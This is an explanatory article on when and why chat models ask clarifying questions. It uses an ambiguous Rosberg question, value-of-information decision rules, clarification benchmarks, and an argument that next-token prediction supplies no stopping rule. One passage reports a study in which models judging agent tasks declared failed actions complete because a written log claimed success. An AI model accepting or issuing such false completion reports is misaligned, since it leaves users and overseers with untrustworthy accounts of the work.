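# Whether large language models ask clarifying questions, and why next-token prediction alone gives them no stopping rule

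## What is a clarifying question, and how does a chat model come to ask one or not?

A clarifying question is one that a listener asks because a request leaves the right response unclear. For example, a pharmacist might ask whether cough medicine is for an adult or a child. Chat models, the large language models behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can ask clarifying questions too. When a request lacks information that the answer depends on, the model must either ask for it or guess.

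The question "When was Rosberg's first Grand Prix?" has two correct answers because it could refer to either of two Formula One world champions, Keke Rosberg or his son Nico. The *Keke Rosberg* page from the FIA, motor racing's governing body, gives the father's first race as the South African Grand Prix on 4 March 1978. *20 years ago*, a retrospective on Motorsport.com, gives the son's as the Bahrain Grand Prix on 12 March 2006.

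One user put this question to four chatbots and described the replies on a web forum. GPT-4o mini and Microsoft Copilot gave Nico's debut and did not mention Keke. Meta AI also answered for Nico and mentioned his father, Keke, only as trivia. Claude 3 Haiku came closest to asking which Rosberg the user meant. It apologised for having no information on Nico's first race, then said that several Rosbergs had raced and that it would need more details to tell which one was meant. But it did not phrase this as a question, and none of the four asked "Keke or Nico?" These are single replies from four models that newer ones have replaced, so they are an example of the problem and don't show how common it is.

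The user assumed that the companies had chosen this behaviour, since the technology seemed capable of better, and wondered why. Another member replied that the behaviour comes from the feedback of the people who train the models and has nothing to do with the network's architecture, or internal design. Whether that reply is right depends on how a chat model produces text and what counts as a clarifying question.

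### Clarifying questions and follow-up questions

Copilot ended its reply by asking whether the user would like to know anything else about Nico's career or Formula One. This is a follow-up question, which seeks more on something already understood or keeps the conversation going. If we counted question marks, we would mistake it for a clarifying question, even though Copilot had already guessed what the user meant.

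*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) uses examples from human conversations to distinguish clarifying questions from questions that ask to hear more. A student tells a teacher that she is the leader of her class, something like a president or mayor, and the teacher asks, "Oh, like a head girl?" This is a clarifying question because the teacher is checking what the student meant. In another conversation, someone says that friends at work are upset because she is leaving for a new position, and the listener asks whether she is happy about the job. That listener has understood her and wants to hear more. The paper also describes a test from earlier work by Benotti and Blackburn. If a question sounds awkward with "O.K." in front of it, it is probably a clarifying question. For example, "O.K. Do you mean Keke?" sounds awkward, while "O.K. Is there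 anything else you'd like to know?" sounds natural.

Clarifying questions are harder to tell apart from follow-up questions in practice. For *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025), three of the researchers labelled a sample of dialogues by hand, and much of their early disagreement was over this distinction. In the 2023 work, Shaikh and colleagues used GPT-4 as a labeller and scored it on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. On clarifying questions, it scored 0.40 with instructions alone and 0.85 when the prompt also included worked examples. Any count of how often models ask clarifying questions therefore depends on how carefully someone has told the labeller what to look for.

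The "O.K." test also mislabels some clarifying questions as follow-ups. If someone asks how much paint a living room needs, the wording is clear and "O.K. How large is the room?" sounds natural, so the test would call the model's question a follow-up. But the model can't work out the answer without knowing the size of the walls. For a model deciding whether to answer, this dependence matters more than how the sentence sounds, so the question is a clarifying one.

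The paint request is underspecified, meaning that it leaves out information on which the right answer depends. The Rosberg request is ambiguous, which means it is a kind of underspecified request whose words allow two distinct readings. Many other underspecified requests, like the one about paint, have only one reading.

Ambiguity takes several forms. Zhang and Choi (2023), in *Clarify When Necessary*, sorted a sample of ambiguous inputs by hand. Among the factual questions, 48% were ambiguous because a word or name could refer to several things, such as *Friday Night Lights*, which is a book, a film and a television series. Another 44%, such as when West Germany won the World Cup, had several correct answers. In the remaining 8%, the literal meaning differed from the probable one. For example, someone who asks for the "real name" of Gwen Stacy in a Spider-Man film may well want the actress's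 name.

### Deciding to ask, choosing the question, using the answer

Zhang and Choi also divide clarifying into three steps: determining whether clarification is needed, what to ask, and how to respond with the new information. In the revised version of the paper, Zhang and Choi (2025) illustrate this with the request "Who won the US open?" A system that answers at once says Novak Djokovic. If the system first asks "Which event?", the user specifies the women's singles, and the system correctly answers Coco Gauff.

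A second reading justifies a clarifying question only if it is reasonably likely. "She's from Boston" could refer to Boston, Georgia, but almost never does, and a model that checked would be tiresome. The information must also be missing from the request, not just from the model's own knowledge. Claude 3 Haiku's reply about Rosberg involved both problems: the request did not specify which driver the user meant, and the model replied that it had no information on Nico's debut. If it had asked and the user had answered "Nico", it still could not have answered the original question. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) also distinguishes recognising that a query is ambiguous from acting on that recognition, since a model might do one but not the other.

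A good clarifying question is one whose possible answers lead to different replies. If a user asks about the US Open, "Which event?" is a good question. "Are you a tennis fan?" would take the user just as long to answer and wouldn't tell the model which event they meant.

A model also may not benefit from the answer to a clarifying question. To test this separately, Zhang and Choi gave GPT-3.5 all the possible readings of each input, had it write the clarifying questions and answers, and then gave these exchanges to other models. On factual questions, GPT-3 went from 51.8% correct to 61.8%. On sentences whose French translation depended on missing context, it picked the intended translation 85.8% of the time, up from 50%, which is chance. However, the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 fell from 50% to 43.2% on the same translations, which the researchers attributed to its poor translation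 ability. These are old models, but in general even the best question helps only if the model can do the task once it has the answer.

### How a chat model produces a reply

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A sampling program draws one token according to those probabilities and appends it to the text. These steps repeat for each token in the reply.

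To turn this into a conversation, developers wrap the text in a fixed format. OpenAI (2025) has published Harmony, the format it uses for its open-weight gpt-oss models. Each message starts with a special marker and a role, such as "user" or "assistant", followed by the content and a closing marker. When a user asks about Rosberg, the model receives the wrapped question followed by the opening of a new "assistant" message, which it then continues. The gpt-oss models first write their reasoning in a message that the user is not supposed to see, and then write the visible reply. They generate both token by token.

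A reply ends when the model produces an end-of-turn token, which tells the surrounding software to stop sampling and wait for the user. OpenAI's Harmony format has a second stop token for when the model has written a call to an outside tool, such as a weather service. OpenAI advises developers to end their training examples with the end-of-turn token. A model thus learns where replies end from examples, as it learns the rest of its behaviour.

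The end-of-turn token does not guarantee that the task is done. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback*, a guide for developers building on Claude, describes replies of two or three tokens with no content, which the system still reports as naturally completed. One common cause is a developer adding a line of user text after every tool result. Claude then picks up the pattern that user text follows each tool result, and ends its turn.

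A question to the user needs no machinery beyond this. "Do you mean Keke or Nico?" is a string of tokens with an end-of-turn token after it, exactly like "Nico Rosberg's first Grand Prix was in Bahrain." The chance that a model asks is the combined probability of all the replies that amount to asking:

P(ask | request) = sum, over every reply r that asks, of p(r₁ | request) × p(r₂ | request, r₁) × … × p(end of turn | request, r)

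The first few tokens often determine whether the model asks a clarifying question. Suppose it gives openings such as "Which Rosberg" or "Do you mean" a total probability of 3%, and gives openings that name Nico nearly all the rest. If the software samples tokens at random according to their probabilities, the model will ask about three times in a hundred. If the software always picks the most likely token, the model will never ask.

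An ordinary chat model has no separate module that checks the request for gaps and holds back the answer until the user has filled them. Anthropic's guide lists seven reasons why a Claude reply can stop, including a finished turn, a length limit, a tool call and a refusal. None marks a question to the user, so a clarifying question in plain text gets the same label as a completed answer. For refusals, Anthropic does run separate classifiers that can stop a reply on safety grounds. Developers could build a comparable check for incomplete requests, and Zhang and Choi built an experimental one that simulates several conversations to estimate how widely users' intentions vary. Even without such a module, the network's ordinary computation may register gaps, but only experiments can show whether it does.

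Rules about when to ask, where they exist, are usually written instructions. The system prompt, a text that a company places ahead of the user's first message, is one place to put them. The one in Anthropic's *Invites système de Claude Opus 5* (2026) tells the model to avoid more than one question per response and to try to address even an ambiguous query before asking. The programmer Simon Willison found a similar passage in the prompt for the earlier Claude Opus 4.7, which says that when minor details are missing, the person typically wants a reasonable attempt, "not to be interviewed first". OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), a public statement of how its models ought to behave, says they should consider which actions are sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent and ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". Its example is an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean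 up my desktop". OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* adds that models carrying out tasks on their own should fill in missing details while carefully controlling side effects. This guidance works only so far as it shifts the probabilities of the tokens.

### Where the probabilities come from

Training sets those probabilities in stages. In the first stage, developers produce a base model using only next-token prediction. They run a huge body of text through the network and adjust it to make the token that came next in the text more probable. A base model continues documents. Given only the words "When was Rosberg's first Grand Prix?", it might produce an answer, more quiz questions, or a forum member's reply, "Which one?"

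The training after that, called post-training, turns the base model into an assistant. It commonly begins with imitation training, also called supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect example conversations in the chat format and train the model to predict the assistant's side of them, again token by token. If nearly all the example replies answer immediately, the model will learn to do the same.

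In preference optimization, people or a scoring model compare two or more replies to the same request, and training makes the model more likely to produce replies like the preferred ones. When one reply asks a clarifying question and another gives a finished answer, the model becomes more likely to ask or to answer depending on which reply was preferred.

In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own replies, each reply receives a numerical reward, and training makes the highly rewarded ones more probable. This overlaps with preference optimization, because the reward often comes from a scoring model trained on human comparisons. The reward can also come from a mechanical check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Developers may reward a single reply or the result of a whole conversation, but only the second method can reward a question for a benefit that first appears two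 turns later.

The forum reply was right that the architecture does not prevent clarifying questions, since the same network can ask or answer depending on its training. But it too quickly attributed the behavior entirely to trainers' feedback, which modifies a base model that already has tendencies from next-token prediction. Whether prediction alone could supply a rule for when to ask is a separate question. Shaikh and colleagues suspected that imitation training and preference optimization make clarifying questions rare, and tested this on models available in 2023.

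### Three senses of "stopping"

People who say that a model does not know when to stop can mean quite different things. In the most mechanical sense, stopping means ending a reply, which the model does by producing the end-of-turn token. Chat models do this in nearly every exchange, whether or not the reply was any good.

Pausing the task to ask is a different matter. Here the model ends its reply before it has done what the user wanted, because it needs something from the user first. All four chatbots in the Rosberg test ended their replies, and none of them paused to ask. (Anthropic's list of stop reasons includes a "paused" turn, but that refers to a limit on rounds of tool use on the company's servers, ten by default.)

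In the remaining sense, a model stops asking because it has enough information. After asking about the size of the living room, a model might ask about the number of coats, then the windows, then the colour of the old paint. At some point no further fact would change the number of tins to buy, and the model should answer. A stopping rule determines, at each turn in the conversation, whether the model has reached that point. The instruction to Claude Opus 5 to ask no more than one question per response is not a stopping rule, because a model could follow it and still ask about the paint for ten turns in a row, or stop after one question without finding out the size of the room.

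## When is asking better than answering?

Whether a chat model has enough information depends on how learning more would change its response. *Informational Substitutes* (Chen and Waggoner, 2017) gives the example of a commuter who can check a forecast before deciding whether to take an umbrella. The forecast helps if she would take the umbrella when it predicts rain and leave it at home otherwise. If she always carries one, the forecast has no value to her, however accurate it is. The value of information is how much learning it before acting improves the expected outcome.

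The calculation goes back to statistical decision theory, and in particular to Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer's *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961). Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply it to language models that talk with users. The model starts with a belief b, which gives each possible user intent θ a probability. U(θ, a) is how good reply a would be for a user with intent θ. A model that answers immediately should choose the reply with the best expected result:

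V(b) = max over replies a of Σ_θ b(θ) U(θ, a)

If the model asks question q and the user gives answer y, the belief changes to b_y, and the model can choose a different reply. The value of the question is the average improvement over all the answers the user might give:

VoI(q) = Σ_y P(y | q, b) V(b_y) − V(b)

The model should ask if some question is worth more than it costs the user. Otherwise it should answer.

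### The rule for a single question

Suppose a request has two readings, the more likely one has probability p, and one question would settle which the user meant. A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores −L. Asking the question subtracts c from the score for the user's time and effort.

- Answering at once with the likelier reading is worth p − (1 − p)L on average.
- Asking and then answering correctly is worth 1 − c.

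Asking is better when 1 − c is larger than p − (1 − p)L, which rearranges to

c < (1 − p)(1 + L)

The right-hand side is the value of the question. The guess would have been wrong with probability 1 − p, and in that case asking replaces a loss of L with a gain of 1.

Suppose 80% of people who ask about Rosberg's first Grand Prix mean Nico. If the user is idly curious, a wrong answer may do no harm, so L = 0 and the threshold is 0.2. The model should then ask which Rosberg the user means only if the trouble of replying is less than a fifth of the value of a right answer. If the user is about to engrave the date on a trophy, a wrong answer might do four times as much harm as a right one does good. Then L = 4 and the threshold is 1.0, so the model should ask even if the trouble of replying cancels nearly all the benefit of a right answer.

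| Probability of the likelier reading | Threshold if L = 0 | Threshold if L = 1 | Threshold if L = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

A model shouldn't ask which Boston someone comes from because, as the bottom row shows, the question is worth very little even when a mistake would be fairly serious.

The calculation assumes that the user's reply resolves the ambiguity. If the user gives a useful reply only a fraction r of the time, and otherwise gives an unhelpful one such as "the racing driver", the value of the question falls to r(1 − p)(1 + L).

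It also assumes that the model must either guess or ask. At p = 0.8 and L = 4, a guess is worth 0 on average, the same as no answer. If L is above 4, the model should decline to answer rather than guess, and asking is worthwhile whenever c is below 1. The model can also cover both readings by giving both drivers' debuts. Reading a few extra words probably takes the user less effort than answering a question, so this may be the best reply for Rosberg. It works less well for the paint request, where every room size has its own answer, and not at all for an assistant about to delete files.

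### Corrections, and uncertainty that doesn't matter

In many conversations the user can correct a wrong answer ("No, I meant his father") and the model tries again. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, include this possibility in their calculation. Let d be the total value the user loses by getting a wrong answer and correcting it. Answering first is then worth 1 − (1 − p)d on average, and asking is better only if c is less than (1 − p)d. With p = 0.8, the user would have to lose more than five times as much value from the wrong answer and its correction as from the question.

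Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built a system, REVOIR, that compares asking with answering by simulating the user's replies. When simulated users could correct its answers, REVOIR asked fewer questions than the other methods tested on the same model, Llama 3.1 8B, and needed fewer clarifications overall, counting corrections. But the argument for answering first depends on the user noticing the mistake. Someone who has never heard of Keke Rosberg won't correct an answer about Nico, and someone who bought too little paint won't find out until it runs out.

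A simpler approach is to keep asking until the model is fairly sure what the user means. This can waste the user's time, because some uncertainty has no effect on the reply. Suppose the model asks, "Do you follow modern Formula One?" A yes might raise the probability of Nico from 80% to 90%, and a no might lower it to 60%. If the user's original question is harmless, the model would answer for Nico in both cases, so asking would not improve the reply. On ambiguous factual questions with GPT-5.4 mini, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that two methods that aim to reduce uncertainty gave answers of nearly the same quality as REVOIR but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

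### Earlier systems

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that weighed asking against acting. "Mixed-initiative" means that either the user or the software can take the next step. LookOut read the emails that a user opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule an appointment. It could then do nothing, ask the user, or fill in the calendar without asking.

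Each option's expected value changes linearly with this probability. Suppose filling in the calendar is worth 1 if the user wants it and 0 if not, doing nothing is worth the reverse, and asking is worth 0.8 either way because it is a small nuisance. LookOut should then do nothing below 20%, ask between 20% and 80%, and act above 80%. Horvitz noted that these thresholds depend on circumstances. For example, an unwanted calendar window is more annoying to someone deep in another task, so the threshold for acting should be higher.

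Rao and Daumé (2018), in *Learning to Ask Good Questions*, applied the value of information to choosing a clarifying question. They used posts from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. In their example, someone wants help configuring environment variables on Ubuntu, a version of Linux. "What version of Ubuntu do you have?" is a good question. The make of the person's wifi card is unlikely to matter, and asking about one exact version and kernel would probably just get a "no". Rao and Daumé scored each question q on a post by averaging over the possible answers:

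EVPI(q | post) = Σ_a P(a | post, q) × U(post + a)

EVPI stands for expected value of perfect information, and U measures how complete the post would be with answer a added. The researchers trained neural networks to estimate both quantities from about 77,000 posts. They also had pairs of experts choose the best of ten candidate questions for each of 500 posts. The experts rarely made the same choice, with agreement of 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But one expert's favourite was usually among those the other found acceptable, with agreement of 0.87, so a request can have several good clarifying questions. The method only ranks questions, so deciding whether to ask at all requires comparing the best one with an immediate answer, as Horvitz did.

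### When one question leads to another

After the user replies, the model faces the same choice again. Mathematicians call this an optimal stopping problem. Let W(b) be the value of having belief b and making the best choices from then on:

W(b) = max{ V(b), max over questions q of [ Σ_y P(y | q, b) W(b_y) − c(q) ] }

The first term is the value of answering now, and the second is the value of asking the best available question and then continuing as well as possible, which may mean asking again. The stopping rule is to answer as soon as the first term is at least as large as the second.

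Because W appears on both sides, the exact solution requires searching every possible sequence of questions and answers. Ten possible questions can be asked in more than 3.6 million orders. *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information* (Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton, 1991) explains that builders of medical expert systems avoided this search by looking only one test ahead. Their systems valued each test as though the doctor would have to act right after seeing its result.

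This shortcut can fail badly, for example with a hall light that has a switch at each end and is on when the switches are in opposite positions. A user away from home asks whether the light is on, and each switch is equally likely to be up or down. A right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and each question subtracts 0.1.

A guess is worth 0.5 because it is right half the time. If the user says that the first switch is up, the light is still equally likely to be on or off. That question alone is worth nothing, so a model that looks only one question ahead will guess immediately. But once the model knows one switch's position, asking about the other raises its chance of being right from 0.5 to 1. After subtracting a penalty of 0.2 for the two questions, asking both is worth 0.8. The model could also ask for both positions in one message, and that single question would be worth 0.5 before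 the penalty for asking.

The light depends on whether two unknown bits differ, a relation known as XOR. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) uses the same structure to illustrate "informational complements", facts that are worth more together than separately. In Chen and Waggoner's everyday example, temperature and dew point are each little help in predicting rain, but rain is much more likely when the two are close. A barometer reading and a cloudy sky are substitutes, because someone who has seen one has less use for the other.

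When facts are substitutes in this sense, each adds less as one learns more, and repeatedly choosing the best next fact achieves at least 63% of the best possible value for a fixed number of facts. Krause and Guestrin proved in *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2014) that the value of information doesn't always diminish this way, because it may take several observations to justify a different action. Chen and Waggoner also showed that for complements, no method can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best value without checking an exponentially large number of combinations.

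Heckerman and colleagues proposed a partial remedy. If no single test is worth its cost, the program ranks the tests by net value and checks whether the top two together are worth their combined cost, then the top three, and so on. If any group is, the program runs the top-ranked test and repeats the process after seeing the result. With a correct value for the pair of switches, the program would ask about the hall light. One-step reasoning may still be good enough for many tasks. Heckerman and colleagues cite a 1968 study in which it did little harm to an expert system's diagnoses of congenital heart disease. The recent systems built by Dong and colleagues and by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also look only one step ahead.

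### When a task is complete

Some requests have a definite answer that follows logically once the user supplies certain facts. For these, researchers can say exactly when the model has enough information, without having to put a price on anything. Li, Kim and Wang (2025), in *QuestBench*, describe such a request as a constraint satisfaction problem, which has five parts:

- a set of variables
- the values that each variable can take
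- constraints that link the variables
- the values that the request already gives
- a target variable, whose value the user wants

In one example from the QuestBench paper, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the user asks how many she has now. The variables are the starting number x₀, the number eaten x₁ and the target y. The constraint is y = x₀ − x₁, and the user has said that x₁ = 1. The problem is underspecified because y could still take many values. A sufficient set is a set of missing facts that, once known, always settles the answer. Here {x₀} is a sufficient set, so one question is enough. Every problem in QuestBench needs just one missing fact.

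*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends this to several questions in a benchmark called MT-InfoSeek. The paper defines the degree of underspecification, k, as the size of the smallest sufficient set. For Janet's eggs, k = 1.

The hall light has k = 2. Its variables are the two switches and the light, and four combinations are possible at the start: up-up-off, up-down-on, down-up-on and down-down-off. If the user says that the first switch is up, up-up-off and up-down-on remain, so the light could still be off or on. If the user then says that the second switch is down, only up-down-on remains. The target is now known, so the model should stop asking.

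The number k describes the worst case, and a lucky answer can end the questions sooner. Huang and colleagues imagine a guessing game in which a swimming animal could be a shark, dolphin, penguin or turtle. To tell all four apart, you need to know whether the animal has gills, lays eggs and has feathers. If it's a shark, the answer about gills is enough. The paper gives the penguin as the case that needs all three answers, but a "yes" on feathers would identify it at once. The turtle is a better example, because some sharks also lay eggs and only the question about gills rules them out.

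Li and colleagues use "underspecified" more narrowly than it was used for the Rosberg request. They call a request ambiguous if it has two readings that each have an answer, and underspecified if a needed fact is missing even under a single reading. The same method can handle both if the intended reading is treated as another variable. In the Rosberg request, the missing variable is then the driver, who can be Keke or Nico, and k = 1.

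Once every remaining possibility gives the same answer, another question can't help with the task, so any effort it takes is a reason to stop. A model that continues is over-asking, whatever the user's priorities. Stopping earlier can be reasonable, since a guess may be good enough when one answer is very likely or an error would do little harm. It is under-asking only if another question would have been worth the effort. Huang and colleagues treat all questions as equally burdensome and test each problem with every possible answer, so a model can't succeed by guessing the most likely one. Their finding that models often stop too soon therefore applies to tasks where the model must be certain.

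### The costs and probabilities a model rarely has

To apply the asking rule, a model needs c, L and p, but an ordinary chat request includes none of them. The same question about Rosberg could come from someone settling a bet or someone filling in a crossword. LookOut's users could enter their own values for each outcome, or directly set the probabilities at which it would ask and act, but most people using a chat window do neither.

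In recent experiments, the researchers set the penalties themselves. Dong and colleagues applied a fixed penalty per question and made a correct medical diagnosis worth ten times as much as a correctly guessed animal. With the same penalty per question, their system kept asking about the medical cases for several rounds after a system with a fixed confidence threshold had stopped. They describe modelling the real effort of answering as an open research problem. In their question-answering experiment, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues penalised only messages that exceeded a word limit, and the penalty increased with length.

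Dong and colleagues got the probabilities by asking GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to state how likely each possibility was. They found these estimates reasonably accurate for guessing animals but less so for diagnosis. Their method equalled or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, but it did worse when the penalty per question was high. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and a penalty of 0.2 per question, it scored −0.96 on a combined set of animal and medical cases, while a system that never asked scored 0. With accurate probabilities, the method should on average do at least as well as never asking, so the model probably overestimated how much its questions would help.

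Overconfidence makes a model guess instead of asking. If it gives Nico a probability of 99% when the true figure is 80%, it calculates the value of asking an idly curious user as 0.01 instead of 0.2. If it leaves out Keke entirely, p is 1 and the calculated value of asking is zero, even for the user with the trophy.

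## Does next-token prediction give a model a rule for when to stop and ask?

A model would not need explicit figures for c, L and p if its training had already taught it when to ask. Training begins with next-token prediction, and a common argument holds that this stage can't give the model a rule for asking, because a system that learns to predict text has no explicit notion of an unfinished task. The argument is right about what the training measures, but people often draw unwarranted conclusions from it.

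### The argument

At each position in a text, the training program looks up the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) gives the standard formula for the error, which is called the cross-entropy loss:

loss = − Σ over texts, Σ over positions k, log p(x_k | x₁, …, x_{k−1})

Here x_k is the k-th token of a text. A token that the model gave a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, one given 0.5 adds 0.69, and one given 0.01 adds 4.61. Training adjusts the network to reduce the total loss.

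The argument then runs as follows:

1. The loss depends only on the probabilities that the model gives to the tokens people actually wrote.
2. It has no term for whether the user's task was finished, what a wrong guess costs, or what the answer to a question would be worth.
3. The model with the lowest possible loss gives each continuation the same probability as its frequency in the training text.
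4. The model learns the end-of-turn token in the same way, so this token marks where texts end and not where tasks are complete.
5. Therefore the best predictor asks clarifying questions as often as people did in similar texts, whether or not asking was worthwhile.

The formula for next-token prediction contains nothing about tasks, costs or questions. Jiang (2023), in *A Latent Space Theory for Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, proved that the best predictor matches the text if the network is flexible enough to represent any distribution and trains on ever more text. Real models only approximate this ideal, but training pushes them towards it.

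The argument doesn't depend on the model writing one token at a time. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) attribute a base model's errors to fitting the distribution of text, by whatever method, and point out that human speakers also produce one word at a time.

A model learns to predict the end-of-turn token in the same way as any other token. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) explains that imitation training has the same objective as pretraining but uses a smaller, better set of texts. Suppose an example reply tells the user to buy two tins of paint and then ends. The loss is lower if the model gives the end-of-turn token a high probability at that point, whether or not two tins were enough. A model whose examples include "Do you mean Keke or Nico?" also learns to stop after the question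 mark, just as it learns to stop after an answer, so some critics are wrong to say that a chat model is built to keep talking and has no natural way to stop.

Models can also mistake a written claim of success for success. *Claim Laundering* (2026) tested models that decide whether an agent's task is finished. When an action had failed but the written record claimed it had worked, the models stopped in 84–96% of cases. Kev-9B was a partial exception. It responded more to the screen than to the log or the claim, but it still declared the task complete after 65% of such failures. This tendency seems to predate the models' training to judge whether tasks are finished. In the base model, the claim raised the probability of stopping by 0.51, while the observed outcome raised it by 0.02, too little to distinguish from chance.

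### A toy corpus

Suppose the training text contains 100 replies to "When was Rosberg's first Grand Prix?", all with the same words before them. In 65 of them the writer answers for Nico, in 25 for Keke, and in 10 the writer asks which Rosberg the other person means. The table gives the average loss per reply for four possible models.

| Model | P(Nico) | P(Keke) | P(ask) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
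| Matches the corpus | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.86 |
| Almost never asks | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| Asks half the time | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 1.23 |
| Almost always asks | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 4.15 |

No model can achieve a loss below 0.86. A model that asks more often than the writers did has a higher loss, even if more questions would have served everyone better.

If the writers who answered were right about what the other person meant, about 72% of people mean Nico (65 out of 90). The asking threshold is then 0.28 for the idly curious user and 1 for the user with the trophy. If the trouble of replying is 0.4, a model that followed the rule would never ask the curious user and would always ask the one with the trophy. The best predictor asks each of them with probability 0.10, as long as they type the same words.

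The way the software picks replies can lower the chance of a question further, to zero if it always picks the likeliest reply. Many systems instead use a setting called temperature, which exaggerates or evens out the differences between probabilities. At a temperature of 0.5, the software squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. For the three replies, this lowers the chance of a question from 10% to about 2%.

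### What the writers knew

The 90 people who answered outright may have had good reasons that don't appear in the text. For example, they may have just been talking about Nico, or watching a documentary about Keke with the person who asked.

Suppose that all 100 writers knew which Rosberg the other person meant, so nobody asked, and 72 correctly answered for Nico and 28 for Keke. The model that best predicts these texts never asks either. It names the right driver only about 60% of the time if it samples its replies (0.72² + 0.28²), and 72% of the time if it always picks the likelier driver. The model learns to guess because it imitates the writers' answers without knowing, as they did, which driver was meant.

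Jiang also shows that, under his assumptions, the probability that such a model gives any given reply differs from an informed writer's by at most ε, the probability that the user meant something else. If the user meant Nico, ε is 0.28, and the model differs by exactly that much, since it names Nico with probability 0.72 and an informed writer would certainly do so. If the user meant Keke, ε is 0.72, so a model can be usually wrong and still be within the limit. Jiang argues that people rarely write messages this ambiguous, because such messages would fail to communicate. But people who share a situation can write them all the time and still understand one another.

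Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, express the problem with a formula from information theory. M is what a speaker means, U is what the speaker says or writes, and C is everything else about the situation:

H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U)

The left side is a reader's remaining uncertainty about the meaning after reading the words. The right side splits it into the part that would remain even if the reader also knew the situation, and the part that knowing the situation would remove. For a 72–28 split between Nico and Keke, the left side is 0.86 bits, where a fair coin toss is 1 bit. If the two people are watching the documentary together, the first term on the right is zero and the second is the full 0.86 bits. Cheng and Cotterell proved that these quantities limit how often any system can recover the meaning from the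 words alone, even after perfect training on unlimited text.

Their model covers one message from a speaker to a listener who shares the speaker's situation. It leaves out conversations in which the two clear up a misunderstanding, so it does not cover clarifying questions. When the user replies "the father", part of C enters the text, and the cap rises. The theorem therefore gives a model a reason to ask, but it does not show that a system trained on text must fail in conversation.

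Contracts contain the same kind of gap, because people who write a clause expect readers to know the definitions elsewhere in the document. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) describes tests of GPT-5.6-terra, GPT-6-astra and DeepSeek Flash on questions about such texts, with and without the definitions. In the contract tests, one model answered a question incorrectly without the definition and correctly with it. Some developers try to repair the training text. *JT-SAFE-V2* (2026) describes a model whose developers added background to its training documents because ordinary text omits or assumes details such as the date, the source's reliability and the author's intent.

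### When prediction can fill the gap

Missing facts do not always matter, because the text may make them predictable. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) removed terms from contracts and had people and language models fill them in. Experienced lawyers got 59% of the terms right, and the models got 88%. The paper estimated that about two-thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about how deals work and one-third from the wording of each contract. When a model can guess this well, asking about every gap would waste the user's time. But it still gets about one term in eight wrong, and the next-token prediction loss gives it no way to determine which of these are worth asking about.

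*Words as Difference Makers* (2026) defends prediction more generally. It argues that a language model's inferences are sound only if nothing matters beyond the tokens it has received, or if those tokens already reflect the influence of whatever else matters, and that the success of language models justifies this assumption in retrospect. The argument is reasonable for requests in general, most of which probably do contain what the answer depends on. But a model can succeed on nearly all requests and still fail on those that depend on something outside the text, such as the Rosberg question.

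*Right Numbers, Wrong Questions* (2026) reports on three studies in which models were given financial queries that lacked a necessary fact and tended to assume a default. One would expect this from a system that imitates informed writers, but it doesn't prove that imitation is the cause. In one study, Gemini 3.8 Flash often gave figures for the wrong measure, but in another, where it could look up the missing fact, it did so every time.

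### When a guess becomes evidence

A model that guesses may then continue as though its guess had come from someone who knew. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, call this a self-delusion and illustrate it with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model trains on records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, which was always the prize. If the expert opens box 1, the model correctly predicts a prize.

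Now the model has to choose a box itself. It doesn't know where the prize is, so it picks either box with probability ½. Having picked box 1, it applies what it learned from the records and predicts a prize with certainty. If θ is the box with the prize and a is the choice, the two calculations are:

P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = 1, when the expert chose

P(θ = 1 | do(a = 1)) = ½, when the model chose without knowing θ

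The symbol "do" marks an action that someone has set from outside, so the action carries no information about what came before. A plain next-token predictor uses the first formula in both cases, because its own tokens look like anyone else's.

In the Rosberg conversation, the model initially assigns a 72% probability to Nico and writes that the first Grand Prix was in Bahrain in 2006. People who wrote this in the training text knew they were writing about Nico, so after writing it, the model continues the conversation as one about Nico, in which nobody would stop to check. If the user then asks how many races he won, it will answer for Nico. This mechanism does not prevent a question at the start of a reply, but it makes one less likely after a guess.

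Ortega and colleagues also simulated a gambler facing five slot machines, where an expert picks the best machine 60% of the time. When the model treated its own earlier choices as the expert's, it tended to repeat them, and two of the three runs they show stuck with a wrong machine. When it treated those choices as its own, all three runs mostly played the best machine by the end. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) gives a driving example with the same structure. A driver brakes for a hazard, braking turns on a light on the dashboard, and a system that imitates the driver may learn to brake whenever the light is already on.

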